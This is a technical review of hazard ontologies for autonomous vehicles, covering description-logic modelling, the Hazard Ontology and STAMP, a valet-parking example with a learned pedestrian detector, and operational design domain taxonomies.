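# Hazard ontologies for autonomous systems and their links to learned components

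## Background: hazards, ontologies and learned components

A hazard ontology is a formal description of what can go wrong with an autonomous system, whom it can hurt, and under what conditions. Engineers write it in a logical language that software can process and use it to connect the safety analysis of a whole vehicle or robot to requirements for its individual parts. The method takes the concepts of hazard, requirement and safety argument from safety engineering, and its logic from knowledge representation, a branch of computer science. Most of the published work concerns automated road vehicles. Much of it deals with a difficult kind of part, the learned component, which developers train on data instead of programming. An example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

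### Why a learned component is hard to reach from a hazard analysis

Safety engineers write hazard analyses in everyday concepts, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, fog reducing visibility, or a vehicle going too fast to stop. A trained detector consists of weights, the numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the network's outputs matched the labels on a set of images. None of these weights is marked "fog" or "half-hidden pedestrian".

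Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, traced the difficulty of assuring learned components to a missing specification and an unreadable implementation. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, requires engineers to specify a component completely and then check each stage of the design against the stage above it. Nobody knows how to do that for a component that recognises pedestrians. Human categories such as "pedestrian" are hard to define by rules alone and need examples as well, which is why developers turn to training. But a training set does not replace a specification, because it covers only the images in it, while a specification also covers inputs that nobody has seen yet, possibly infinitely many of them. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the training set may miss them.

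In the same report, Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends would still work if either the specification or a readable implementation were missing. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of the methods in each group still work. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still work, but only 26% of the verification methods do. These scores date from 2018 and depend on the two researchers' own judgement of which methods apply. Still, they suggest that a specification is worth having even if the network stays opaque, because testing depends on it heavily.

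*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the Merriam-Webster definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which taken literally excludes someone in a wheelchair. Writing "person" instead fixes the wording, but a larger problem remains, the semantic gap between the concept in a specification and the image that the component receives.

Engineers can write a partial specification. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what one for pedestrians may include: their pose, extent, movement and activity; factors that affect how well the system perceives them, such as lighting, occlusion, clothing and how crowded the street is; and a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario. Most of this list is vocabulary, which can be kept in an ontology.

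A gap in the vocabulary can lead to harm. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian steps out between two of them. The engineers never specified "occluded area" as something that can occur on the road. The car may therefore follow its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake, and if perception is a trained model, its developers had no reason to label occlusions in the data either. The remedy in the data is to require that the training set contain labelled occluded areas, but deriving that requirement from the hazard is difficult. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for safety and artificial intelligence, developers begin the AI safety work after the system-level analysis is finished, and the specification gives no specific method for connecting the two.

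### The basic terms

ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and hazards make that definition concrete. For Salay and Czarnecki, a hazard is a state or event of the system that can cause a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. In the case by Nolte and colleagues, the hazard is the potential injury of a road user, and the collision is a "hazardous event". *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency-braking system with a trained pedestrian detector, names its hazards after the detector's errors: "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes when no pedestrian is there. These usages refer to different parts of one causal path, which runs from an error through a dangerous state of the vehicle to an injury, so two engineers can approve the same list of hazards and mean different things by it. It is most convenient to follow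 Salay and Czarnecki and define a hazard as a state or event of the system that can lead to harm, because this separates hazards from the errors that precede them and the injuries that follow.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system's designers intend it to function. These conditions include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. Fog is a reason not to drive unless the ODD includes it, in which case the detector has to cope with it.

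A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a system or component must do, or how rarely it may fail, so that a hazard stays under control. Engineers begin with broad requirements, called safety goals, and refine them until they reach individual pieces of hardware and software. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies to machine learning an older formula by Zave and Jackson for what has to hold at the end of this refinement:

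D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification of the machine and R for the requirement, while ⊨ means that the right side follows from the left. If D is false, R can fail even if the machine satisfies S. With a learned component, part of D may never be written down, because the component depends on the unstated assumption that the world resembles its training images.

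An assurance case, which many authors call a "safety case", is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets out the hazards, the safety goals, how those goals were refined, and the test results, so that a reader can trace the finished software back to the hazards.

A learned component is a part of the system that acquired its behaviour by training on data. This is narrower than the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, which covers any construct that makes inferences and is not completely defined by human knowledge. Nolte and colleagues point out that the ISO/PAS wording also includes expert systems that reason over an ontology. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) count the computing platform as part of the component, along with the trained model, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which sets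 out a method for building safety arguments about machine learning.

### How an ontology differs from a glossary and a taxonomy

A glossary defines each word in prose. A taxonomy arranges the words by kind, so that a pedestrian is a kind of road user and a van a kind of vehicle. An ontology also records properties, other relations (for instance, that a van can hide a pedestrian) and statements that always hold, all in a form that lets a program draw conclusions from them. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving* (Luettin, Monka and colleagues, 2022) repeats the usual computer-science definition of an ontology as a "formal and explicit specification of a shared conceptualization".

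The relations matter most for a safety argument. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), published by the motor-industry consortium MISRA, explains that this is because anyone who argues that a vehicle is safe makes assumptions about roads, services and people that are someone else's responsibility. Drawing the relations makes those assumptions visible.

Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) published the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology as open source in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*. A few of its entries show how an ontology differs from a glossary or a taxonomy. A "spatial object" is defined in prose as any physical object with a geometrical representation, which a glossary could include. A "dynamical object" is a kind of spatial object, a relation that a taxonomy could record. But a logical axiom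 defines a "non-moving dynamical object" as exactly a dynamical object whose velocity is 0.0. A program given a car's measured speed can therefore work out whether the car is standing still without anyone having labelled it.

"Shared" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a safety case that relies on a pedestrian detector's false negative rate, the proportion of pedestrians it misses. Calculating that rate requires test images that people have labelled. If the labellers left out a man sitting on the kerb, failing to detect him does not count as a miss, so the rest of the safety case has to use "pedestrian" in the same restricted sense.

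### General statements, individual cases and the reasoner

Engineers usually write such an ontology in a description logic, a formal logic in which a program can decide whether one statement follows from others. The ontology is a pair O = (T, A), where the T-Box T holds general statements and the A-Box A holds statements about individual cases. Luettin and colleagues use "ontology" only for the general part and call the whole, including the data, a knowledge graph.

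A small T-Box about pedestrians could contain these lines:

- Pedestrian ⊑ Vulnerable_Road_User (every pedestrian is a vulnerable road user)
- Occluded_Pedestrian ≡ Pedestrian ⊓ ∃occluded_by.Vehicle (an occluded pedestrian is exactly a pedestrian whom some vehicle hides)

The A-Box describes a particular scene:

- Pedestrian(p1), Vehicle(v7), occluded_by(p1, v7) (p1 is a pedestrian, v7 is a vehicle, and v7 hides p1)

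A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from the two parts together. Here it derives that p1 is a vulnerable road user and an occluded pedestrian, though nobody entered either fact. It also detects contradictions. One test question that Westhofen and colleagues set for their ontology is whether a perceived pedestrian moving at 40 km/h is consistent with the modelled knowledge. If the T-Box limits pedestrians to a lower speed, the reasoner reports a conflict. It cannot determine whether the speed measurement was wrong, the detector misclassified a cyclist as a pedestrian, or the engineers set the limit too low.

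A person or program also has to fill the A-Box, which raises the semantic gap again. In *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the rule for a pedestrian crossing applies when a pedestrian is near it, and "near" depends only on the zones that the modellers drew, with no distance in metres. Once that fact is in the A-Box, the logic is exact, but it does not determine whether the sensor data justify entering the fact.

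Authors differ on what belongs in the T-Box and what belongs in the A-Box. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis and Operational Design Domain* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) puts "rain is a subclass of weather conditions" in the A-Box, as a relation between two individuals. The paper's axioms for that relation specify only what it may connect, so a reasoner would not conclude from them alone that a case of rain is a case of weather, although it would from an ordinary T-Box statement.

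### The costumed pedestrian

Suppose a perception system misses a person in a carnival costume because the outline looks like nothing in its training data. The A-Box for that scene then contains no traffic participant. An ordinary database treats a missing record as a negative one, so it would answer "is anyone there?" with no. A description-logic reasoner makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement α that it cannot derive from the ontology O is unknown rather than false. Formally, O ⊭ α does not imply O ⊨ ¬α.

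Westhofen and colleagues use this case. The reasoner cannot derive that the scene contains a traffic participant, but it does not conclude that the scene is empty. An engineer can then ask it more specifically whether the ontology entails that no vulnerable road user is close to the road. The ontology does not entail this, and the vehicle's software can pass that answer on.

This gain is modest. The reasoner has not found the person in the costume, and it also returns "unknown" for nearly every empty patch of road. A car that stopped at every unknown could not drive, so the designers still have to decide how it should respond. To derive that a lane is clear, the reasoner needs a positive statement, for example that a sensor covered the whole lane and would have registered anyone in it. That statement is an assumption about the learned component, and engineers can test it once it is written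 down.

### Automated valet parking

Researchers have tried several of the published methods on an automated valet parking system developed by the European research project FOCETA (Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy). The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the system drives it to a free space. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's parts. A planner calculates a collision-free path from the drop-off zone to the space, and a path follower keeps the car on it. The object detector is a neural network for detecting people and obstacles. An emergency brake stops the car whenever the detector recognises an obstacle within a safety distance. The main safety requirement is: "The ego vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians, unless its velocity is zero."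 The ego vehicle is the car that the system controls. The exception covers a person who walks into the car while it is standing still, which counts as its safe state.

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023), an earlier account by the industrial partner DENSO, begins the safety goal with the words "Within the ODD", which the later wording drops. This matters because without those words the goal would also apply on an icy ramp, and their ODD excludes ice. Their version of the system has a second learned component, the controller that tracks the planned trajectory. They tested the whole system in simulation. In one scene, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars, the nearer one may hide the other from the camera, and the hidden one steps into the car's path.

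The ODD caps the car's forward speed at 2.8 metres per second, about 10 km/h, and the emergency brake must decelerate it by at least 7 metres per second squared. At those values, the car needs about 0.56 metres to stop once the brake takes full effect. Detection is harder than braking, and the requirement demands braking only if the detector has found a pedestrian close by. A missing detection therefore has the same effect as an empty lane, although the open-world assumption forbids inferring an empty lane from a missing detection. For example, Esen and Liao found that the detector usually failed to recognise animals, which were absent from the training images.

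Engineers have to build a chain between the top requirement and the detector's weights that runs from hazard through operating conditions, requirement, data, evidence and monitoring to revision. Nolte and colleagues judged in 2025 that first steps towards such a chain existed, but that nobody had yet fully connected one to the needs of AI components.

For the valet system, the hazard is a moving car that does not brake for a pedestrian in its path. The operating conditions narrow down when this can happen, for instance in poor light or when one person hides another. Engineers then derive a requirement that the detector locate pedestrians within a set distance of the car, with no more than a stated error. The data must contain the people and conditions that the requirement covers. The ontology can be used to sort these data, as in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based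 Systems* (2024), which uses ontology concepts to divide a dataset into separate groups. Test results on the data become evidence in the assurance case. Once the car is in use, monitors check for anything the analysis missed, such as animals. Engineers then add new images and retrain the detector, and, as Sorokin and colleagues stress, they must also update the assurance case.

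## Writing hazards as ontology entries

To enter a hazard in an ontology, engineers must first decide what sort of thing a hazard is, and the usual definitions leave that open. EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, defines it as "a condition that could lead to an accident". The safety researcher Nancy Leveson defines it as a system state or set of conditions that leads to an accident under worst-case environmental conditions. *An Ontological Interpretation of the Hazard Concept for Safety-Critical Systems* (Zhou, Hänninen and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that such definitions look consistent until someone tries to apply them. A reader cannot tell whether the hazard is the state of the system alone or the system together with its surroundings. It is also unclear what a "condition" is, since the word could cover an object, a property, a relation or an event.

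In the valet parking system, the two readings give different hazards. If a hazard describes only the system, the hazard is that the car is moving and not braking, which happens on almost every trip through an empty garage. If it also describes the surroundings, the hazard is that the car is moving towards a pedestrian and not braking. Salay and Czarnecki define a hazard as a state or event of the system that can cause a crash, which is closer to the first reading, although their example of following another vehicle too closely involves a second vehicle.

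An older informal model, the hazard triangle, divides a hazard into a source (such as fuel), an initiating mechanism (such as a hardware failure) and a target or outcome. Zhou and colleagues tried it on a typical line from a hazard list, "insufficient fire fighting capability". Safety engineers want this entry on the list, but it fits none of the three parts. The lack of firefighting does no harm by itself, so it is not a source. It is a standing state, not an event, so it is not an initiating mechanism. It need not result from an accident, so it is not an outcome.

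### The Hazard Ontology

Zhou's group, at Mälardalen University in Sweden, built its Hazard Ontology on the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), whose categories fit any subject. UFO separates objects, such as a train, from events, such as a collision, which unfold over time. It also separates an object's kind, such as person, from its roles, such as driver, which a person has only while driving. A disposition is a property that shows only when something happens, as a train's kinetic energy does in a crash. A relator connects several things, such as a person and the track they are crossing. A situation is a portion of the world made up of such pieces. A situation triggers an event, which brings about another situation.

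In these terms, a hazard is a situation that can trigger a mishap, meaning an accidental event that injures people, damages the environment or causes a large financial loss. The surroundings are therefore part of the hazard. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a train that has run past a red signal before a crossing used by cars and pedestrians. They require every hazard to contain four parts:

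- a **hazard element**, an object in a role that carries the harmful property (the train, as the thing that is moving);
- a **harm truthmaker**, the harmful disposition itself (the train's kinetic energy);
- a **mishap victim**, whoever or whatever may suffer the damage (the cars and people at the crossing);
- an **exposure**, the relation through which the harm can reach the victim (the cars are at the crossing towards which the train is running).

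The causes have a parallel structure. An initiating event brings about the hazard, as when the driver fails to slow down for the signal. An initiating condition is the situation that triggers this event, such as strong sunlight disturbing the driver. The objects in this condition have initiating roles and dispositions called initiator factors. The sun is the disturbance source, and its factor is its brightness. The driver is the disturbance receiver, with the factor "susceptible to glare".

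"Initiating" is a relative term, because any initiating event has earlier causes. A hazard or a mishap can also trigger an event that brings about another hazard, as when a first collision leaves a wreck on the line. Analysts have to decide for themselves where to stop tracing these chains.

Zhou and colleagues drew all this as a class diagram with eleven main concepts. In description logic, part of the core would read roughly as follows:

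- Hazard ⊑ Situation ⊓ ∃contains.Mishap_Victim ⊓ ∃contains.Exposure (every hazard is a situation that contains at least one possible victim and at least one exposure)

The translation brings two difficulties. First, ordinary description logic has no operator for "can", so an axiom that every hazard triggers a mishap would mean that every hazard ends in an accident. Second, under the open-world assumption, if an entry names no victim, the reasoner infers that an unnamed victim exists instead of reporting an error. Engineers who want to find incomplete entries need a separate query that flags missing values.

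### What the hazard descriptions of a train project left out

Zhou and colleagues applied the ontology to 45 hazard descriptions from an industrial passenger train project. They put six questions to each description:

1. Is it a situation or an event?
2. If it is a situation, can it trigger a mishap, or is it only a condition that comes before a hazard?
3. Which objects does the situation contain?
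4. Which properties does it contain?
5. If it is an event, can it bring about injury, loss or damage?
6. Who or what would suffer?

"Object on the track, when train is approaching" easily meets the criteria for a hazard. It is a situation that can trigger a collision, and it contains a train with kinetic energy, an obstacle and an approach relation between them. Both the train and the obstacle may be victims.

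Other descriptions were weaker. "Fall from moving train" was listed as a hazard, but it is a mishap because it is an event that injures the person who falls. Analysts still have to explain how such a fall can happen, for example with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an event back to combinations of causes. "Harmful chemicals" names something dangerous but doesn't say who could be harmed or how they would be exposed, so an engineer can't derive a requirement from it.

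"Train getting stuck on the line" has the opposite defect, since it gives the cause but not the hazard. The analyst probably thought it obvious that another train might be approaching. But if a later project reuses the list for a line with only one train, a stuck train may no longer be a hazard, and the engineers couldn't tell that from the description.

The comparison also showed that a stuck train and an object on the track fit the same hazard pattern, in which something moving approaches an obstacle. The train is the obstacle in the first case and the moving object in the second. An analyst can look for new hazards by taking a known pattern and asking which other objects could fill its roles.

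Zhou and colleagues sorted the 45 descriptions themselves and do not report how many had each defect. Their findings show that such defects occur in a real industrial list, but not how common they are or whether two analysts would sort the list the same way.

After using the ontology to check hazard lists, the group used it to produce them. In *An Ontological Approach to Hazard Identification for Safety-Critical Systems*, Zhou, Hanninen and colleagues start from a written description of the system and list its objects, their roles and the relators between them. They identify which roles could be harmed. From each of these victims, they follow the relators to the connected roles and look for dispositions that could cause the harm.

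Their test case was a robot that helps frail patients stand up, walk and sit down. In the standing-up task, the patient is "being lifted" and the robot's handles are the "lifter". One hazard comes from the handles' disposition to move too fast, and another from the patient's inability to hold on. The method produced 21 types of hazard across eleven use cases. An earlier published analysis of the same robot had found 16 using a variant of HAZOP. In HAZOP, analysts apply guide words such as "more" or "late" to the parts of a design. The ontology method also needed less input, because it used only the text of the use cases, without diagrams of the robot's behaviour.

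The margin of five, 21 types against 16, is weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues claim that each of the 16 HAZOP types has a counterpart among their 21, but "robot shutdown during its use" and "frequent false positive alarms" have no obvious match. They also did not apply their own six questions consistently. They criticise the HAZOP list for including mishaps, such as a collision between robot and patient, but their own list includes "fall of the patient from the robot seat", which is also a mishap.

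### An entry for the valet car

Applied to a valet car that misses a pedestrian behind a parked car, the definitions give the following entry.

| Concept | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment objects | Valet car, pedestrian, parked car, object detector |
| Initiating condition | In poor light, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, and the camera sees only part of her |
| Initiating roles | Parked car as the thing that hides; pedestrian as the partly hidden person; detector as the observer |
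| Initiator factors | The parked car blocks the view; little of the pedestrian shows; the detector tends to miss partly hidden people |
| Initiating event | The detector reports no pedestrian in a run of images, so the emergency brake does not act |
| Hazard | The valet car keeps moving, without braking, towards a pedestrian in its path |
| Hazard element | Valet car, as the thing that is moving |
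| Harm truthmaker | The valet car's kinetic energy |
| Mishap victim | Pedestrian, as the person in the path |
| Exposure | The pedestrian is in the path of the moving car, within the safety distance |
| Mishap | The moving car hits the pedestrian |

The rows show where a safety measure would act. A lower speed limit reduces the kinetic energy, and a barrier that keeps people out of the garage removes the exposure. Retraining the detector changes one initiator factor.

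If the parked car hides the pedestrian completely, no detector could find her from the camera image. The entry then has to describe the speed at which the valet car passes an area hidden from its view, which the planner controls. An analyst who writes only "pedestrian behind parked car" does not distinguish a partly hidden pedestrian from a completely hidden one, and may assign the requirement to the wrong component.

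The detector's factor also differs from the others because engineers have to estimate it. They can measure how much of the view a parked car blocks, but they cannot read a tendency to miss partly hidden people from the network's weights, and the tendency does not show every time. Suppose testers show the detector 400 images of half-hidden pedestrians in poor light, and it misses 12. The estimated miss rate is 3%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. That interval is valid only if the images are independent of one another and resemble what the camera will see in the garage. Successive frames of one video are not independent.

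The initiating event in the table is a run of misses that lasts until the car can no longer stop in time, so its rate differs from the miss rate per image. Missing a pedestrian in one image does little harm if the detector finds them in the next. But misses tend to come in runs, because the light and the pedestrian's position change little between frames. Testers therefore have to measure the runs as well as the rate per image.

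The number needs a place in the ontology. In *Ontological Foundation of Hazards and Risks in STAMP*, Ahmad, Kostov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of likelihood, following the earlier Common Ontology of Value and Risk. A triggering likelihood belongs to a type of situation and is the likelihood that it triggers a certain type of event. A causal likelihood belongs to a type of event and is the likelihood that it causes another. For the valet car, the chance that a half-hidden pedestrian in poor light leads to a run of misses is a triggering likelihood, and the chance that such a run leads to a collision is a causal one. Both depend on more than the detector. The entry should also name the detector version and the test data, because retraining changes the number. "Poor light" needs a unit and limits, which makes it an ODD attribute, a measurable property of the operating conditions.

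An ordinary description-logic reasoner can store a miss rate and check whether it is below a limit, but it cannot multiply likelihoods along the chain to calculate collision risk. Engineers need a separate probabilistic model for that.

*Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, by Adach, Ali and colleagues, analyses a similar case in a quarry where driverless dump trucks and wheel loaders work alongside people and an excavator with a human driver. In one of its three scenarios, a dump truck fails to detect a worker in bad weather and hits him. Bad weather is the initiator factor, and the failure to detect the worker is the initiating event. So far this agrees with the valet entry.

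In the rest of the quarry entry, Adach and colleagues record "a dump truck hits an operator" as the hazard and "an operator is injured" as the mishap. By Zhou's first and fifth questions, hitting the operator is already a mishap because it is an event that injures someone. They also give the disrupted object detection as the harm truthmaker and "detection" as the exposure. This choice is defensible, since Zhou and colleagues allow a harm truthmaker to be a critical property whose breach leads to harm, such as a task's deadline. But it leaves out the truck's speed and weight, so an engineer working from the entry will think of improving the sensors before slowing the truck.

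Adach and colleagues concluded that the ontology can identify hazards that arise between machines as well as within them. They worked through three scenarios they chose themselves and did not compare the result with another method. They also found that the approach produces a lot of data and were developing a tool to handle it.

### Hazards in control loops

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller acts on a process through actuators, receives feedback through sensors and keeps a model of the process's state. Accidents happen when the control loop fails to enforce a safety constraint. Analysts use STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, to look for ways this can happen.

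Ahmad and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, turned the model into an ontology. Two of its axioms state what a hazard is:

- Hazard ⊑ (= 1 inheresIn.Risk_Enabler) (every hazard is a property of exactly one object, the one mainly responsible for the accident)
- Hazard ⊑ (≥ 1 violates.Constraint) (every hazard violates at least one constraint)

In this ontology, a hazard is a disposition that manifests in an accident. Ahmad and colleagues also started from UFO, but they classify hazards as situations. If an engineer merged the two ontologies and the result declared that no situation is a disposition, a reasoner would infer that hazards cannot exist. A shared foundation makes such a disagreement visible, but someone still has to resolve it.

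The axiom about a single object fits poorly with one of the paper's own examples of a hazard, two aircraft flying too close together, because it is hard to see which aircraft has the hazard as its property. Zhou's ontology handles this case simply, by treating the distance between the aircraft as an exposure relation within a situation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint axiom also has a gap, because an accident may be of a kind that nobody foresaw, so that no constraint was written for it. They close the gap by linking every loss to a constraint to avoid that loss. The axiom then always holds, but it gives the analyst no new information about unforeseen accidents.

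A second module lists what can go wrong in a control loop. Feedback may be missing or late, a measurement may be inaccurate, the controller's model of the process may be wrong, or a second controller may issue conflicting commands. In the valet car, the detector is part of the feedback path. When it misses the pedestrian, feedback is missing, the controller's model shows a free path, and the controller issues no brake command. This breaks the constraint that the car must not move towards a person within the safety distance.

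Ahmad and colleagues model many of these faults as yes-or-no properties. A sensor has a disposition to operate, and the property "isAdequate" is either true or false. This works for a camera with a broken cable, but for a detector that finds 97 of 100 half-hidden pedestrians, somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable before "isAdequate" can be given a value.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the ontology on an accident over Iraq on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot asked his wingman whether he saw two enemy helicopters. The wingman confirmed only that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot went ahead with the attack. The ontology classifies the hazard as an inadequate control action, taken too early, which violated the constraint that control actions must be on time. The group wrote eight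 questions that the ontology should answer, applied five of them to the last three minutes of the accident, and had two domain experts check the results. Prague Airport and Czech Airlines Technics had tried STAMP in their operations, but the paper omits their cases because of confidentiality. It lists the reliance on one simple example as a limitation.

The Hazard Ontology suits the early stage of a project, when engineers have a description of the system but no design of its controls, and they want to know who could be hurt and how. It is also better for checking an existing hazard list, because a missing victim or exposure is easy to spot. The STAMP ontology is more useful when every component may work as designed and the danger comes from how they interact. One of its examples is a mid-air collision after an aircraft's collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave conflicting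 advice. The valet car could have a similar problem if the planner and the emergency brake issued conflicting commands, and the entry above would not prompt an analyst to look for it. However, using the STAMP ontology requires engineers to first draw all the control loops, which takes a lot of data and expertise.

The two approaches also differ over probability. Leveson considers probabilistic risk assessment unsuitable for systems that depend on software and complex human decisions, partly because nobody knows how to assign a failure probability to factors such as a poor safety culture. A detector's miss rate is easier to estimate, since testers can run the detector on thousands of images. For learned components, there is a good case for keeping the likelihoods in the ontology and using the control loop to find where they matter.

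### Adding mitigations and attackers

The Hazard Ontology ends with the accident and does not record what engineers do to prevent it. In *Mitigation Ontology For Analysis of Safety-Critical Systems*, Ali and Lundqvist extend it with faults, errors and failures to describe causes, and with safety goals, requirements, safety mechanisms and safe states to describe mitigation. The requirements follow ISO 26262 from the safety goal down to hardware and software.

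Their one worked case is an autonomous vehicle in fog. The fog scatters the sensor signals, the vehicle's perception goes wrong, and a collision follows. The safety goal is to minimise the risk of wrong perception in fog. They derive a functional requirement for redundant cameras, lidar and radar from this goal, and then a technical requirement for at least two different types of sensor for each critical perception function. The software requirement is to check the sensors' data against each other, and the hardware requirement is to mount the sensors in separate places so that one cause cannot disable them all.

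This chain covers only the arrangement of the sensors. No requirement limits how often the trained perception software may miss an obstacle in fog, or specifies that the training data must include fog. An entry for the valet car would need both requirements. The fog case and seven competency questions (questions that an ontology should be able to answer) are the only support Ali and Lundqvist give for calling the ontology complete for identifying hazards and their mitigations. Some of the questions are undemanding, such as "What is Verification and Validation?", which a glossary could answer. Ali and Lundqvist also carried out only the first two of the five steps in the method they followed, stopping before design and implementation.

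Security engineers have their own terms for causes and losses, some of which overlap with the Hazard Ontology. Adach merged the two in *A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats*, producing an ontology with 17 concepts and 49 relationships. Six concepts come from safety, six come from security, and five are shared. In the merged ontology, for instance, an initiator factor in safety is the same concept as a vulnerability in security, and an initiating event is the same as an incident.

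The first of these matches fits the valet car well. The detector's tendency to miss partly hidden people can lead to an accident, and an attacker who learned of it could exploit it. With a shared concept, engineers record the tendency once and both teams see it.

Other matches lose information. Adach treats "hazard" as equivalent to "consequence", which the safety standards cited in the paper define as the outcome of an event. But a hazard in Zhou's sense is the danger before the accident, while there is still time to act. In Adach's scenario, a hacker feeds false data to the system that manages an electric vehicle's battery, the battery explodes, and an operator is injured. Adach records the explosion as the hazard, although it is an event and can no longer be prevented once it has happened.

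Adach evaluated the ontology against lists of quality criteria, with 17 competency questions, and with the battery scenario, also set in a quarry. The answers to the questions come from an unrelated case, a data breach through a web attack. No outside analysts tried the ontology, and no side-by-side trial supports the claim that it works similarly to HAZOP and STPA. The extensions therefore show that safety, mitigation and security concepts fit into one diagram, but it is still unknown whether engineers find more hazards with the ontology.

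### Letting rules suggest missing causes

Once hazards are in an ontology, a program can look for links that the analysts overlooked. In *Using Ontologies to Support Model-based Exploration of the Dependencies* (2015), Parisaca Vargas and Bloomfield tried this on the preliminary hazard worksheet of a light-rail project. Such worksheets list each hazard with its causes and consequences, and are often so long that even experts miss connections between distant rows.

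The program needs the location of each hazard or cause, the process it affects, and the objects involved in that process. Under one rule, roughly stated, situation p might relate to situation q if p affects a process that involves object o, q is located at o, and p is located in the larger object that o belongs to.

The worksheet listed "LRV stopped adjacent to a wayside fire" as a cause of a fire on the light-rail vehicle (LRV). The rule flagged this cause as possibly related to fires on the station platform, in the tunnel and along the track. A platform fire may spread to a vehicle stopped beside it, so an analyst can link the two fires in the ontology, with the platform fire as an indirect cause of the vehicle fire.

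A second rule matches descriptions that overlap in meaning. It paired "insufficient warning before gate descends", listed as a cause in one row, with the failure of the crossing's warning system, listed as a hazard in another. This pairing added another indirect cause of a road vehicle breaking the gate and blocking the track.

The rules rely on shared places and processes and don't represent how one event physically leads to another. In the valet system, the first rule would usefully link a lighting failure in the garage to the hazard of the undetected pedestrian. It would also link a jammed entrance barrier to that hazard, because the barrier is also in the garage and affects driving. The analyst has to reject the second link, and a large worksheet could produce many like it.

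Parisaca Vargas and Bloomfield leave the final decision to the analyst. They cite Trevor Kletz, a chemical-industry safety expert, who held that artificial intelligence could not replace the analyst in a HAZOP study because logic is only one part of human intelligence and the knowledge required is broad as well as deep. They aimed only to find relations among facts that the analysts had already written down. They demonstrated their approach on two small extracts from the worksheet, and a fuller validation on medical infusion pumps and an electronic voting system was still in progress. They thought Protégé, the ontology editor they used, might create extra work for the analyst, and recommended building a simpler interface on top of it.

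## Describing the operating conditions

The hazard entry for the valet car gives no unit or limits for "poor light". Before engineers supply them, they have to decide which set of conditions they are describing. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, defines an operational domain as any set of operating conditions. Besides the ODD, it names the target operational domain (TOD), which is the set the vehicle will meet where it is deployed, and the current operational domain (COD), which is the set around it now. Ice is outside the valet car's ODD, but if a garage's ramp freezes in January, ice belongs to the TOD, and on a frosty morning it belongs to the COD as well.

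Conditions inside the TOD but outside the ODD need the most care. ISO accepts that no practical ODD description will cover everything in a TOD, and asks for an objective boundary between the two and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves its ODD. The standard is less clear about which domain should be larger. One passage describes the TOD as often larger, but in another, the ODD of any system operating in a TOD is expected to contain the whole TOD. The passages are consistent only if the first describes practice and the second sets a requirement. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes many misunderstandings about ODDs to ambiguous terms and proposes formal definitions of both domains.

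### Published vocabularies

Engineers can take their terms from a standard or write their own. The taxonomy in ISO 34503 is based partly on a British one, PAS 1883, which Khastgir (2020) wrote in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. Both sort conditions into scenery (things that stay in place, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather and other atmospheric conditions) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). PAS 1883 classes parking areas as a type of drivable area. ISO still lists the first edition of ISO 34503, from August 2023, as the published one. The British Standards Institution, BSI (2025), has since rewritten PAS 1883 as guidance for applying the ISO standard and removed the content that the standard superseded. An engineer starting today would therefore take the taxonomy from ISO 34503 and use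 PAS 1883 for examples.

Some documents still refer to the older text. ASCS's *ODD*, a reference page for the ontology of the labelling standard OpenLABEL, cites Section 5 of PAS 1883 without giving a year. Readers may not find the cited passage in the 2025 edition, so a trace link to a standard should include the edition.

Under Khastgir's 2020 text, anyone who defines an ODD in broad terms must comply with all the narrower attributes beneath those terms, even ones the definition never mentions. A supplier who writes only "rainfall permitted" has therefore promised that the car can cope with very heavy rain. Users may add their own attributes but should avoid any that conflict with the existing ones.

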